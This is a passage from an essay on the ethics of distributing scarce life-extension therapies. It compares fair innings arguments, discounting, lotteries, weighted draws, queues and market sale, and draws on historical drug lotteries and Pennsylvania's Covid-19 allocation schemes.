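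Much of this guidance used age to help predict who would survive on a ventilator, which has little to do with who has already had a fair share of life. Planners for a gerotherapy could not use the German test to choose among applicants, because nearly all of them would survive the next few months. If planners ranked applicants by age, they would have to justify it on grounds of fairness.

Age is also an imperfect guide to who has had a good life. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, cites the philosopher Christine Overall, who argues that the young are not the only people who have missed the chance to enjoy life, because racism, sexism and other injustices have denied it to many older people. Davies also reports the charge that age-based triage systematically disadvantages Black patients and so amounts to "racism without racists". The direction of the effect depends on the rule. Black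 Americans die younger on average, so a rule that favoured people with short lives would tend to help them, while one that favoured the young would treat two 60-year-olds alike even if their prospects were very different.

### Bostrom's four ways of counting a life

Giving priority to the youngest patients in intensive care usually helps the people who would otherwise have the shortest lives, because a 25-year-old who does not get a ventilator may die at 25. The same rule does not have this effect for gerotherapies, because a healthy 25-year-old who goes without one will probably live to about 85.

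Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which length of life might affect a person's priority. He is writing about superintelligence, but the same distinctions apply to a queue for treatment. He starts from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and asks who counts as worse off. It could be the person with the fewest years remaining, the person who has had the fewest years so far, or the person whose whole life will be shortest. Or a life might be complete at about 70, so that dying earlier is bad but living longer adds little.

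Bostrom tests these views on a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of a therapy would let one of them live to 50. If years already lived count, the 10-year-old should get it, having lived fewer. If years remaining count, the 20-year-old should, having only ten left. If total years count, their claims are equal. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. He thinks the claims are equal, or perhaps that the 20-year-old's is stronger.

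This is a good objection to putting the youngest first, but it does not apply to the fair innings argument. Someone who believes in a fair innings of 70 can also call the case a tie, because both patients would fall 40 years short without the therapy.

In rich countries, if life expectancy keeps rising at recent rates, Bostrom expects people of about 80 to have the shortest total lives of anyone now living, because children can look forward to decades of medical progress and a centenarian has already lived longer than most people will. A prioritarian who counted total years would then give extra weight to 80-year-olds. But if death rates stopped falling, those who had reached 80 could expect longer total lives than the young, some of whom would die before 80.

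Bostrom rejects the idea of a full cup because he thinks it confuses age with what usually comes with age, such as pain, loneliness and lost abilities. If a treatment removed those, he sees no reason why a year should lose its value because 70 others came before it. Even now, many old people value their time highly. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

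The study is decent evidence that a year at 85 is worth a lot to the person living it. But the fair innings argument is that an 85-year-old has a weaker claim than a 30-year-old, and the study doesn't show otherwise. A rich person who is out of cash and needs a taxi might get as much use from £100 as a poor person, and we might still think the poor person should have it. Bostrom also distinguishes how much someone would benefit from how strong their claim is, so his case against the full cup doesn't refute the fair innings argument.

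### What counts as a normal span

A fair innings scheme needs an age threshold, and life extension makes it harder to choose one. Farrant (2009), in *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans*, argues that the threshold must rest on a biological limit to human life. If medicine can slow ageing, there is no such limit, and the argument can no longer justify refusing care to people past the threshold. A defender could reply that a fair innings was always a social standard, like a minimum wage, and that societies can set one without a biological limit.

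A social standard can change, however. Bostrom notes that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably rise to match. Suppose everyone would die at 85 without treatment, and one person in ten has had a dose that adds 60 years. The average lifespan is now 91, so an untreated person who dies at 85 falls six years short. When half have had the dose, the average is 115 and the shortfall is 30 years. Treating more people would therefore strengthen the claim of those still untreated. If the standard were fixed at 75, the untreated would never have a claim, however long others lived, because they would all reach 85.

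### One dose and three candidates

Suppose a single dose adds 60 healthy years to the end of a person's life, whenever they take it. Three people aged 80, 60 and 25 want it. Without it, they would all die at 85, in 5, 25 and 60 years respectively. With it, each would live to 145.

Added up plainly, the gain is 60 years whoever gets the dose. Discounting later years, as NICE does, separates the three. Bostrom uses 3 per cent a year as a medium rate. If someone would otherwise die in T years, the value today of the 60 extra years is:

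∫ e^(−0.03t) dt, from t = T to t = T + 60, which is about 27.8 × e^(−0.03T)

| | Aged 80 | Aged 60 | Aged 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years left without the dose | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| Value of the gain, not discounted | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Value of the gain at 1.5 per cent | 36.7 | 27.2 | 16.1 |
| Value of the gain at 3 per cent | 23.9 | 13.1 | 4.6 |

An official who wanted the largest discounted gain would treat the 80-year-old. That ranking comes entirely from the discount rate, which is a weak basis for deciding who lives to 145, because each of the three would enjoy the extra years just as much when they came.

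The result is different under the fair innings argument. If a fair innings is 75, none of the three has priority, because all of them will reach 85 without the dose. But if officials count only the years people have already lived, the 25-year-old goes first because they are furthest from 75. The complete lives curve also favours the 25-year-old.

Now suppose that enough doses for everyone will arrive in ten years. The 60-year-old and the 25-year-old will still be alive and will lose nothing by waiting, but the 80-year-old will have died without a dose. All three live to 145 if the 80-year-old gets the dose now, but only two do if either of the others gets it. So treating the oldest first saves 60 years of life without shortening anyone else's life, whatever the discount rate.

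| What decides priority | Only one dose ever | More doses in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest discounted gain | Aged 80 | Aged 80 |
| Fewest years left | Aged 80 | Aged 80 |
| Fewest years lived so far | Aged 25 | Aged 25 |
| Shortest total life | Tie | Aged 80 |
| Falling short of 75 | Nobody | Nobody |

The new doses change the ranking by total life because the two younger candidates can now expect to live to 145, while the 80-year-old would die at 85. Bostrom similarly argues that once people can foresee a medical breakthrough, those who will die just before it arrives become much the worst off. A rule that favoured the youngest would let the 80-year-old die without extending anyone else's life.

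Real people do not know when they will die. If the yearly risk of death is again 2 per cent at 70 and doubles every eight years, just over half of 80-year-olds would die during a ten-year wait, compared with one in eight 60-year-olds and fewer than one in a hundred 25-year-olds. Treating the oldest first would still save the most lives, but some 60-year-olds would die waiting. The conclusion also assumes that a dose works equally well at any age, and would not hold if it only prevented further ageing.

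Persad and colleagues warn against assuming that a shortage is temporary. If it lasts, a person whom officials plan to save later will need a dose that someone else also needs. The warning is sound, but it does not restore the case for favouring the young. They defended age-based rules on the grounds that everyone gets a turn at each age. People who are 80 when the first gerotherapy appears could not have taken it at 25, so a youngest-first rule would give them no turn. Most of today's 25-year-olds would get a turn under an oldest-first rule, provided supply kept up with the number of people growing old.

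### Arguments for giving it to everyone

Masny argues in *Healthspan extension, completeness of life and justice* that governments should develop treatments that extend healthy life and offer them to everybody as a matter of justice. He imagines a technology that adds at least 20 healthy years. He defines a complete life as one with enough achievement, love, contribution to society, recognition and pleasure. Poverty, discrimination and disability force many people to choose among these. Someone who works long hours in a warehouse may have no time for a serious project of their own, and many women have to choose between a demanding career and children because fertility falls in their thirties. With more healthy years, people could do these things one after another, recover from bad luck, or save for a degree and take it at 45.

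Masny thinks the conclusion follows from any plausible principle of distribution, whether it aims at equality, priority for the worse off, or enough for everyone. He considers the objection that governments should tackle poverty directly, and replies that refusing people life extension in the meantime would be like withholding today's imperfect cancer drugs to hasten the search for a cure.

The philosopher Douglas MacLean (2024) sees no reason to think a society is better for having fewer people who live longer, and so no justification for rich countries to spend health budgets on lengthening the normal lifespan. Much of the public may not share this view. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a survey of 198 Britons, 69 per cent of whom preferred a population of 2 million living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75. The preference faded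 at around 150 years. When the smaller population lived to 200, only 52 per cent chose it, which is effectively a tie in so small a sample. But MacLean and the survey both compare whole populations, so neither gives an 80-year-old who is already alive a reason to accept dying at 85.

Masny's argument is more persuasive as a case for wide access than as a guide to who goes first. His reasons suggest starting with the people who have had the fewest opportunities, but he rejects testing applicants for this because the test would be intrusive, it would stigmatise those who passed, and no official could gather enough information to apply it properly. He therefore recommends offering the treatment to everyone without conditions, which is not possible while doses are scarce.

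Wareham works out what a fair innings approach would require in practice. He considers drugs that might mimic a very low-calorie diet, which lengthens life in many animals. If the aim is to bring everyone up to a normal healthy span, a health service should give such drugs to people who would otherwise fall short and refuse them to people who have passed it or soon will. It would have to use information, perhaps about income, race or genes, to predict who will die early. Wareham thinks such predictions are possible but imperfect and controversial. A health service that used race to decide who could have a drug would repeat the mistake of the old kidney formula, even if this time the aim was to help.

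Sorting patients would hardly be worthwhile if the drug were cheap. Wareham supposes a pill that costs £1 a day, is taken from age 20 to 100, and adds 17.5 QALYs. The total cost is £29,200, or about £1,670 per QALY. At that price it would be simpler to give the pill to everyone, and he has since argued that equal access would be fairest even in developing countries. Sorting makes sense only when a treatment is scarce or very expensive, which is also when mistakes about who will die early would do the most harm.

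### What adding up years leaves out

A scheme that only maximised years of life could do something terrible once the gains became very large. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it does not kill them. Launching it at once raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below about 97 per cent. A footnote adds that one could read that chance more generally as the share of humanity expected to die. An online critic of the paper saw what this implies. Out of every 100 people, 97 could die immediately, and the model would still count the result as a gain if the other three lived 1,400 years each:

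3 × 1,400 = 4,200 years, compared with 100 × 40 = 4,000 years

Bostrom does not recommend any such bargain and says that his models alone do not support any policy. His later models also assume that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, but this weakens the case for the bargain less than one might expect. If we apply the rate he takes from health economics to plain years, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. The total value would then still be higher even if 92 people in 100 died.

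The same calculation could arise in an allocation scheme without anyone killing anybody. Suppose 100 people aged 30 are about to die of an infection. For the same money, a health service could cure them all, giving each 40 more years, or give three of them 1,400 years each and let the rest die. Maximising years favours the three. Oddly, giving priority to the individuals with the most to lose favours them too. Each of the three would lose 1,360 years if the service cured everyone, while each of the other 97 would lose only 40 if it didn't.

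The reason to cure everyone is that otherwise 97 people would die at 30. A fair rule therefore has to consider each person's total lifespan and give heavy priority to those whose lives would be shortest. If the priority were only mild, a large enough gain for a few people could still outweigh it. The fair innings argument is most useful here because it puts bringing people up to a normal lifespan ahead of adding any number of years beyond it.

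Past that span, a scheme still has to deal with people who want another dose. Suppose someone who took the dose at 80 is now 140 and wants a second, while an untreated 60-year-old wants a first. Without it, the 140-year-old will die in five years and the 60-year-old in 25, so at a 3 per cent discount rate their gains are again 23.9 and 13.1 years. An official who maximised gains, or who favoured those nearest death, would choose the 140-year-old, and could give the same person another dose every 60 years. Counting total years prevents this, because without the new dose the 60-year-old would die at 85 and the other at 145.

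Harris feared that applying a fair innings rule to life extension would mean killing people once they had lived their allotted years. Refusing second doses until everyone has had the chance of a first would be far milder, since the 140-year-old would die of old age, as untreated people do. Refusing further treatment would be harsher if it were a monthly infusion, because staff would then have to stop treating a healthy person they had kept alive for decades.

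## Choosing patients by lottery or by place in the queue

Rules based on need or age leave many ties. For example, 70-year-olds in England might all qualify for a gerotherapy when the NHS could afford only a few courses at first. Officials could draw names at random or treat people in the order they applied. Either way, they would not have to compare one person's life with another's. But a queue favours people who hear about a treatment early and can reach it easily, while a draw can include everyone who qualifies.

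### The lifeboat and the dialysis machine

An American judge recommended drawing lots in United States v. Holmes in 1842. The year before, the ship William Brown had sunk, and nine of the crew and 32 passengers had escaped in an overloaded longboat. The following night some of the crew forced 12 of the male passengers, but no sailors, into the sea. A passing ship rescued the others the next morning. Alexander Holmes, the only crewman the authorities could find, stood trial in Philadelphia. The judge told the jury that any sailor not needed to work the boat should have gone before the passengers, and that people with equal claims should have drawn lots. The jury convicted Holmes of manslaughter, and he got six months in prison.

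The legal scholar Edmond Cahn later objected that nobody had the right to choose who would drown, by lot or otherwise. He thought that if no one volunteered, they should all have waited and died together. This is levelling down, making people more equal by making some worse off and no one better off. A better objection is that a draw among everyone aboard might have drowned the only people who could row. The judge had allowed for this by exempting sailors who were needed to work the boat.

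James Childress made a similar argument about dialysis in a 1970 article, *Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?*, which opposed committees like Seattle's. He proposed that doctors first exclude patients whom treatment was unlikely to help, and that chance decide among the rest. He argued that an equal chance respects people's equal worth as human beings, even though they differ in usefulness. Losing a draw is bad luck and doesn't imply, as rejection by a committee does, that someone else deserved to live more.

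*Patients selected for dialysis* summarises a 1969 investigation that found only one American hospital choosing patients by lottery, the Los Angeles County–USC Medical Center. In a typical week, six to ten patients urgently needed a place, and the hospital chose at random among those who had shown they could cooperate with treatment. Staff judged this partly by whether patients kept their appointments, which is harder for someone without a car or paid leave.

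The main objection to Childress is that a lottery takes no account of how much each patient would benefit. It could give the machine to someone who will gain four months instead of someone who would gain 40 years. Equal respect surely doesn't require a hospital to treat those losses as equal. But often nobody knows who will gain more. The British kidney specialists in the 1980 experiment disagreed about most of their imaginary patients, and drawing lots among the patients they disagreed about would have been more honest than claiming to rank them.

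### Taurek on numbers and Broome on claims

The philosopher John Taurek went much further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined having a drug that one man, David, needs all of to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek said he would toss a coin, to give all six an even chance. He reasoned that nobody suffers five deaths. If David got the drug, more people would die, but none of them would lose more than David would have lost without it.

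Tossing the coin saves three people on average, while giving the drug to the five would save all five. Taurek defended the coin toss partly by arguing that David could keep the drug if he owned it, and that what was permissible for David could not be wrong for a stranger. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) objected to this last step. Someone may be allowed to save their own arm rather than a stranger's life, but a bystander who would lose nothing either way has no such excuse for saving the arm.

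Taurek also made an exception that covers most health services. If all the people of an island had paid for a rescue ship, he thought its captain could rightly go to the larger group, because each islander would have agreed to that policy before knowing where the danger would strike. Publicly funded doses are much like that ship, so even someone who accepts Taurek's argument could let a health service treat five people rather than one.

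John Broome (1984) gives a less extreme defence of lots in *Selecting people randomly*. He thinks fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, where a claim is a reason why a particular person is owed something. Two people with equal claims to a single dose should therefore get equal amounts, but half a dose each may save neither. Drawing lots at least gives each an equal chance, which partly makes up for the loser getting nothing.

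This account oddly implies that pouring the dose down the sink would be perfectly fair. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as writing that people with equal claims "have been treated with perfect fairness" so long as they all get the same amount, however small. He can accept this because he thinks fairness is only one consideration, and the good of saving a life outweighs it. He answers the objection about benefit in the same way. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that we should save the five anyway, because that much extra good overrides fairness.

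However, Broome does not say how much benefit would outweigh a loss of fairness, so an official still has to decide how many extra years would justify skipping the draw. In *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, Lazenby (2014) thinks Broome overvalues the draw itself, and that officials should first make the outcome as fair as they can and use chance only after that. If one candidate clearly had a stronger claim, Lazenby would give them the dose, while Broome might give them only a better chance of it.

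### Streptomycin, Betaseron and the first HIV drugs

The best-known early medical lottery was also an experiment. From 1946 to 1948, Britain's Medical Research Council tested streptomycin against tuberculosis of the lungs. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* reports that the government could afford enough of the drug for only 55 patients in the trial. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill had been calling for randomised trials for about a decade, and the shortage helped him win the argument because random assignment would share out the drug fairly and also show whether it worked. Hill drew up the random sequence. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* describes how the Council kept it in sealed envelopes so that no doctor could steer a favourite patient towards the drug.

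The other 52 patients got only bed rest, the usual treatment, and did not know they were in a trial. Within six months 14 of them had died, compared with four of the 55 on streptomycin. But the bacteria often became resistant, and after five years 35 of the 52 on bed rest and 32 of the 55 on streptomycin had died. Tuberculous meningitis killed nearly everyone who caught it, and the Council gave those patients the drug without drawing lots or keeping a comparison group. A few people, including George Orwell, got streptomycin privately from America.

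In 1993 the American company Berlex Laboratories ran a much larger lottery, for its drug Betaseron, the first that seemed to slow multiple sclerosis. Berlex had enough for about 20,000 patients, perhaps a fifth of those who could benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lottery Set Up for Dispensing New MS Drug*. The Roanoke Times' *MS Patients Angered by Plan for Drug Lottery* (1993) gave a range of 12,000 to 20,000. Neurologists registered their patients, and 67,000 people entered, according to Lewin's *Experimental Drug is Prize In a Highly Unusual Lottery* (1994). Each entrant therefore had an 18 to 30 per cent chance of being in the first group to get the drug.

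A computer put all the entrants in a random order, so those who missed the first group kept their place on the list and moved up as production grew. The company expected everyone to have access by about 1995. It also charged according to ability to pay; otherwise, many winners could not have afforded the drug. But patients had to inject it every other day indefinitely, so each winner needed a continuing share of the supply, and new places depended on increased production. Many patients were angry, largely because nobody had warned them of the shortage.

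Two years later Roche held a lottery for saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor, a type of drug that blocks an enzyme HIV needs to copy itself. The Pink Sheet's *Roche's Invirase (saquinavir) expanded access lottery to be managed by Parexel* reported 2,280 American places. Alberto Avendano, a patient advocate, had proposed the lottery because companies feared running out if they supplied every dying patient who asked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New AIDS Drug to Be Offered Via Lottery* (1995). Roche also took some account of need by reserving 60 per cent of the places for patients with the fewest CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, as Veeva's *A study of saquinavir used alone or in combination* records.

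*Aids victims in drugs lottery* (Hunt, 1995) reported that thousands of Americans were entering a drug lottery and that the losers would go on a waiting list. A British campaigner called the lottery "inhuman". POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, later called such lotteries immoral and counted the places three companies had offered: 4,000 for saquinavir, 1,480 for ritonavir and 1,500 for indinavir. It objected mostly to how few places there were, which no method of choosing patients could have fixed. American regulators had approved all three drugs by March 1996, but about 50,000 Americans died of AIDS in 1995, so even a wait of a few months mattered a great deal. Winning was also risky, because adding one new drug to others that were failing gave the virus a chance to become resistant. The first people to get a gerotherapy would also be taking the least tested version of it.

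### Free doses of a $2.1 million gene therapy

The most bitterly disputed draw was for Zolgensma, the gene therapy for babies with spinal muscular atrophy, which destroys the nerves that control muscles. One infusion cost $2.1 million in the United States. From 2020 Novartis gave away up to 100 doses a year in countries that had not yet approved it. According to Novartis' *AVXS-101 Managed Access Program*, an outside firm drew names every two weeks without knowing who the patients were, and children who were not chosen entered the next draw if they were still medically eligible. At most, 100 doses a year allowed about four per draw.

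Patient groups objected before the first draw. SMA Europe's *AVXS-101 (Zolgensma®) to be made available globally through a controversial programme* (2019) welcomed the free doses but protested that a "blind draw" would replace medical assessment and that thousands of babies would have to compete for treatment. Fierce Pharma's *Zolgensma for free* reported that the British group TreatSMA was also unconvinced by a lottery. These groups had a good point about urgency, because the nerves do not grow back and a baby who is not picked in several draws may lose the ability to swallow or breathe unaided.

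But ranking the babies by urgency would have been difficult. Miller (2022), in *Allokation von einmalig zu applizierenden Arzneimitteln bei Kindern in globalen Compassionate Use-Programmen*, explains that doctors had no agreed scale for it, that many countries lacked the genetic tests, and that experts might not have agreed in time to help the patients. Miller suggests the simpler test of whether a child can get another treatment. The drug nusinersen, for instance, was already available in Germany but not in many poorer countries. Novartis could have checked this easily and then drawn lots among the children who had no alternative.

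The programme treated nearly 300 children from 40 countries before it closed in 2024, according to Novartis' *Zolgensma global Managed Access Program*. Miller reports that most governments had allowed the draw because they could not think of a more practical method.

### How a weighted lottery works

A weighted lottery gives every candidate some chance but gives some people a higher one by a published rule. Imagine 20 doses and 100 applicants, 25 of whom get double weight. If p is the chance for an ordinary applicant, the expected number of winners must equal the number of doses:

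75p + 25(2p) = 20

125p = 20, so p = 0.16

Ordinary applicants have a 16 per cent chance of getting a dose, and favoured applicants have a 32 per cent chance. The favoured group gets eight doses on average, instead of the five it would get if everyone had the same chance.

To get exactly these odds, officials can draw eight names from the group of 25 and 12 from the group of 75. If they instead gave each of the 25 people two tickets, the chances would be about 30.4 per cent for the 25 and 16.5 per cent for the 75, because officials would ignore a person's second winning ticket.

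The advantage also shrinks as more people qualify for it. If 50 of the 100 applicants had double weight, their chance would fall to about 27 per cent, and if all 100 had it, everyone's chance would return to 20 per cent. Groups that already have extra weight therefore have a reason to oppose giving it to anyone else.

### Pennsylvania's lotteries for Covid-19 drugs

Hospitals in Pennsylvania used weighted lotteries twice during the pandemic. In its *Ethical Allocation Framework for Emerging Treatments of COVID-19*, the state's Department of Health told hospitals to avoid both a purely random draw and first come, first served, because neither would narrow the gap in deaths between rich and poor areas or do the most good for the community.

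The first lottery was for remdesivir, an antiviral drug, in the spring of 2020. White, McCreary and colleagues (2022) report in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* that 21 hospitals pooled 55 courses for 93 patients over 24 days. The hospitals raised the chances of people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods by a quarter, and did the same for essential workers such as bus drivers. They halved the chances of patients who would probably die of another illness within a year. If the ordinary chance was 50 per cent, a nursing-home aide from a disadvantaged neighbourhood had a chance of 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 75 per cent.

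Patients from disadvantaged areas had an average 57 per cent chance of receiving the drug, compared with 48 per cent in an equal draw. Patients near the end of life had a 26 per cent chance, compared with 42 per cent in an equal draw. Black and white patients received the drug at almost the same rate, 61 and 59 per cent. Each patient had only one draw, because Covid-19 progressed too quickly for them to wait for the next shipment.

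The second lottery began in December 2021 and was for an antibody injection that protected people whose immune systems could not respond to vaccines. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how the same health system searched its records for everyone eligible, so that patients did not have to apply. It entered the 10,834 people at the highest risk in a draw for the first 450 doses, and entered the 1,800 of them who lived in the most deprived areas twice. That made 12,634 entries, so a patient entered once had about a 3.6 per cent chance and a patient entered twice about 7.1 per cent. Patients from the most deprived areas won 131 of the doses, when an equal draw would have given them about 75.

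Only 125 of the 450 winners had the injection. Another 181 declined when staff first reached them, 86 never answered the telephone, and most of the rest turned out to be ineligible. Three of the 41 Black winners received it, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. The numbers are small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The health system had arranged transport and clinics near poor neighbourhoods, but equal offers still did not lead to equal treatment. It offered unused doses to other patients and held a new draw roughly every two weeks. By late February 2022 everyone in the highest-risk group had received an offer, and the lottery ended.

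### Why a queue is not neutral

Childress regarded first come, first served as another form of chance, as fair as a lottery. That is reasonable when patients cannot choose when they arrive, such as when they need intensive care after a heart attack. It is much less reasonable when they have to find out about a treatment and apply for it.

Roche showed the difference when it offered early access to another HIV drug, Fuzeon. POZ's *Fuzeon Fever* reports that the company had 168 places for several thousand Americans who had run out of other options, and filled them through a first-call, first-served hotline. Only 65 listed doctors could use it. Most patients had no chance because their doctor was not on the list, and the others depended on how quickly someone at their doctor's practice could dial.

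Miller thinks the same would have happened if Novartis had replaced its Zolgensma draw with a queue. Families with poor internet access would have applied later, and doctors who already worked with the company could have learned how and when to apply before anyone else. Some American states gave hospitals remdesivir on request, according to *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation*. That probably helped hospitals with staff free to fill in the forms.

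A queue that starts at diagnosis has a similar bias, because people who see a doctor regularly get diagnosed sooner. The old kidney formula made this worse by starting Black patients' waiting time later. People who can reach any hospital at short notice also have an advantage, because they can join the shortest queue. Those who care for a parent or work shifts have to use the nearest hospital.

Queues need very little administration, and patients know roughly when their turn will come. Many people also feel that someone who has waited five years should go ahead of someone who joined last week, though this assumes that both could have joined at the same time.

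The problem would be especially bad for a treatment against ageing. Kidneys fail at different times, so new patients arrive gradually, but every older adult would already be ageing when regulators approved the treatment, and millions of people would race to join the queue. A health service could avoid this by keeping registration open for several months and then putting the applicants in random order, as Berlex did. People would still know their place in the queue, and no one would gain by applying early.

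### Repeated draws and the advantage of the young

Most people who wanted a gerotherapy could survive losing the first draw, so officials could hold another each year and keep the losers in. This would make a lottery far less harsh than it was for babies with SMA. If 100 candidates were competing for 20 doses a year, and nobody joined or died, everyone would have a dose by the fifth draw, and the lottery would decide only how long each person waited.

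In a longer shortage, equal tickets would give older people a lower chance of ever winning. If everyone had a 5 per cent chance in each yearly draw until they won or died, and the risk of dying rose with age as in the earlier examples, older people would be more likely to die before they won.

| Age at the first draw | Chance of winning in the first year | Chance of ever winning |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 92% |
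| 60 | 5% | 66% |
| 80 | 5% | 39% |

The young do better because they live to enter more draws. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023) discusses a related objection by Gerard Vong, who argues that Broome's account gives unfair results when a lottery extends over time. The lottery in the table is fair if people have an equal claim to a chance of treatment this year. If their equal claim is to a chance of treatment before they die, the 80-year-old needs a yearly chance of about 12 per cent, roughly two and a half times the 60-year-old's.

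### Which weights to use

That calculation supports giving extra weight to people who are likely to die before the next draw, provided the treatment would still work for them. Officials could base the weights on age. This would be gentler than treating the oldest first, because some 60-year-olds would win every year. If nobody knows yet whether the treatment reverses ageing or only stops it, a strict ranking based on the wrong guess would send every dose to the wrong people, while a weighted draw would misdirect only some doses.

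Extra weight for people from poor areas is also defensible, because without treatment they would die younger on average. Hospitals in Pennsylvania gave a different reason, partly that crowded housing and public-facing jobs exposed people to infection, which doesn't apply to ageing. An address is easy to check but is a crude measure of disadvantage. Fewer than half of the eligible Black patients in the antibody lottery lived in the most deprived areas, and some comfortable people live there too. With decades of healthy life at stake, some comfortable people from elsewhere would move there to qualify.

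The case for giving essential workers priority is much weaker, since most of them could keep working while they waited for a gerotherapy. Miller's suggestion to prioritize research participants seems better, because volunteers in early trials would have accepted unknown risks to produce a treatment that other people want. That priority should also cover volunteers who received the placebo.

Pennsylvania's hospitals used weights of both 1.25 and 2 for people from deprived areas, in different lotteries. No experiment can show which weight is right. But officials can publish the weights and the resulting chances of being selected before registration opens, so that people can argue about the rule before they know who has won.

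### Selling a winning place

A lottery winner might prefer money to the treatment. If a dose would add 60 healthy years, some people would pay millions for it, and a poor winner could use the money to support a family for life. The buyer and the winner would both agree to the sale, and it is not obvious that anyone else would be worse off, since the same number of people would get the treatment.

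If winners could sell their doses, the rich would soon end up with them, and the lottery would decide only who got the money. Weighting the lottery to help people with short lives would mostly give them something to sell. Anyone in debt would also find it hard to resist pressure to sell, which might come from relatives or creditors.

Officials could make selling pointless by assigning each place to a named person and returning it to the draw if that person declined. A rich buyer could still pay a winner to withdraw, but the place would then go to someone chosen at random. Pennsylvania's health system worked much this way, and it allowed no one to get the antibody outside the lottery. The rule is easiest to enforce if a nurse checks the patient's identity and gives the whole treatment in one visit. A winner given a year's supply of pills to take at home could sell them, and the clinic might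 not find out until a blood test showed that the patient had never taken any.

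## Letting price decide

Stopping lottery winners from selling their doses achieves little if the manufacturer can sell doses itself. Unless someone sets another rule, it will sell to whoever will pay. In a country with a public health service, private clinics could treat rich patients while officials are still deciding whether to fund anyone else. Some advocates of life extension think early sales to the rich would eventually help everyone, because most new technologies start out expensive and get cheaper.

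### How price would share out the first doses

Suppose, as before, that manufacturers make a million courses of a gerotherapy in the first year. A seller who wanted to sell them all for as much as possible would set the highest price that a million people were willing and able to pay. The property firm Knight Frank estimated that about 2.3 million people had more than $10 million in 2024. They could buy every course at $1 million each, and more than half of them would still go without. Someone spending a tenth of their fortune would outbid a nurse who offered everything she owned for 60 more years of life.

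Selling has advantages over the other methods. No committee has to compare people's lives, and nobody gains by exaggerating an illness. A high price, unlike a lottery, also encourages other companies to make the treatment. But what people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as on how much they want to live, and when fortunes differ a thousandfold, wealth determines the outcome in almost every case.

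### The case for selling to the rich first

Rich people already pay for much of the research. Dal Maso (2025), in *Welcome to the age of longevity capitalism*, puts the initial funding of Altos Labs, which works on cellular reprogramming, at about $3 billion. Dal Maso, a critic of the industry, thinks wealthy investors want longer lives for themselves first and will offer them to others later, "if at all". That may be true of many investors, but a laboratory can make the same discoveries whatever its backers' motives.

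Early customers can also repay the cost of development. Suppose a company spends $3 billion developing a one-off treatment that costs $5,000 a course to make. If it sells the first 10,000 courses at $305,000 each, those buyers cover the $3 billion, and the company could then treat everyone else for little more than $5,000 each. Whether it would do so depends partly on how often people need the treatment. The richest buyers of a one-off treatment don't come back, so the company has to cut its price to find new customers. If people needed an infusion every month, the same rich customers would keep returning, and a company with a patent could keep the price high for years.

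Selling treatments could do the most good by speeding up production. In the earlier example, doubling output every year instead of raising it by 20 per cent brought the last treatments forward from year 36 to year 12. Selling the first million courses at a million dollars each would raise $1 trillion. If that paid for enough factories to double output every year, it would save more lives than any method of ranking patients, and most of the people saved could never have paid the original price.

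This works only if a lack of money limits production and the owners spend the extra revenue on factories. A government could get part of the benefit without selling every course of treatment. It might let the company auction one course in ten, on condition that the proceeds go into new factories, and distribute the other nine by lottery.

Advocates add that the first buyers take the risks. In *Will Increased Lifespans Be Only for the Rich?*, the advocacy site Lifespan.io describes them as playing "guinea pig" for everyone else. This argument is weaker because, where regulators require trials, volunteers take the first risks before anyone can buy the treatment, as the glaucoma patients did with ER-100. Treating paying customers could still reveal rare or late side effects, but only if clinics kept good records and compared their customers with similar untreated people. Rich people live longer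 anyway, so a careless clinic could easily credit its drug with years its customers would have lived without it.

### Davis's argument against a ban

Some philosophers would hold back life extension until everyone could have it. In *Collective suttee* (2004), the philosopher John Davis compares this policy to suttee, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, because people who could have lived on would have to die along with everyone else. In *New Methuselahs* (2024, first published in 2018), Davis argues that life extension is good on balance and that governments should fund the research aggressively.

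Davis regards a ban as levelling down, since it would shorten some lives without lengthening any. In an article for The Conversation, he points out that nobody wants to ban transplants even though there are too few organs. Harris gives the example of twins with cancer, one curable and one not, and says nobody would leave the curable twin to die out of fairness to the other. Davis adds that a ban might delay the day when the treatment became cheap enough for everyone.

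He thinks justice requires society to subsidise access as far as it can afford to, rather than simply leaving the treatment to those rich enough to buy it. Davis told the John Templeton Foundation that the first drugs would probably make inequality worse for a time, but that government support could solve the problem. He also proposes extra taxes on people who extend their lives. But if a course cost £360,000, as in the earlier example, officials could pay for only some people and would still need a rule for choosing them.

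The comparison with organs is also weaker than it seems. Transplants are legal, but American law bans selling organs, and few people call that ban levelling down. If there are only a million courses of treatment, each one a rich person buys is one that somebody else cannot have, and giving it away by lottery instead would make the winner better off. Davis's objection applies when manufacturers can make more at a known cost, because a purchase then takes nothing from anyone else and forbidding it would help nobody.

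### Weighing those who have access against those who don't

Davis divides people into the Haves, who can afford life extension, the Have-nots, who can't, and the Will-nots, who could have it but refuse. Banning life extension would deprive the Haves of decades or centuries of life. Without a ban, the Have-nots would live as long as they do now, so their burden must be something other than lost years. One possible burden is that their deaths would become worse, since dying at 80 seems a greater misfortune if people in a richer neighbourhood live to 190.

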